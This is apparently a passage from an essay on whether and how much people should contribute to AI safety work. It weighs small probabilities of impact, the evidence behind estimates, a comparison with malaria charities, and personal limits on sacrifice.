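One response is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. But then whether work counts depends on how people divide it. A contribution that adds two in a million to the chance of success would count, while the same work split into four projects would not, because each project would add only half in a million. Together, the 10,000 contributors would also change the chance of success by 2 percentage points, which few people would ignore.

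A better response is to ask what evidence supports the estimate. A driver who fastens a seat belt for a short trip acts on a chance smaller than two in a million, but accident statistics show that the danger is real and that seat belts work. Nobody has comparable evidence about the alignment tax, which is a reason to prefer work with early results that people can check, such as whether a company adopted a safeguard and whether it caught anything.

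Other causes may also do more good. If the safety budget is $100 billion, a ten-thousandth of a tenth of it is $1 million, or about $350 a life if it saves 2,900 lives. If a malaria charity could save a life for $5,000, the same $1 million would save 200 people, and AI safety would seem 14 times better. But if the tax could be anything up to 1,000 times the budget, the estimate for AI safety falls by a factor of about seven, and the 40% chance of doing harm reduces it by another factor of five. The malaria charity would then save more lives. A donor who is unsure which figures to trust could reasonably choose either, or support both.

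If a person's contribution saved thousands of lives on average, a duty to do as much good as possible would leave them little time or money for anything else. Yudkowsky says he worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed close to 50%, partly burned himself out, and later allowed himself to do less. Moellendorf distinguishes between hope that is permitted and hope that is required, and the same distinction applies to work. Someone can have a good reason to work on AI safety without being at fault for doing something else.

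Health and family also limit how much people who choose this work can give to it. Staying within those limits may achieve more in the long run. Someone who gives a tenth of their income for 30 years contributes three years' income, which is more than someone who gives everything for two years and then stops.
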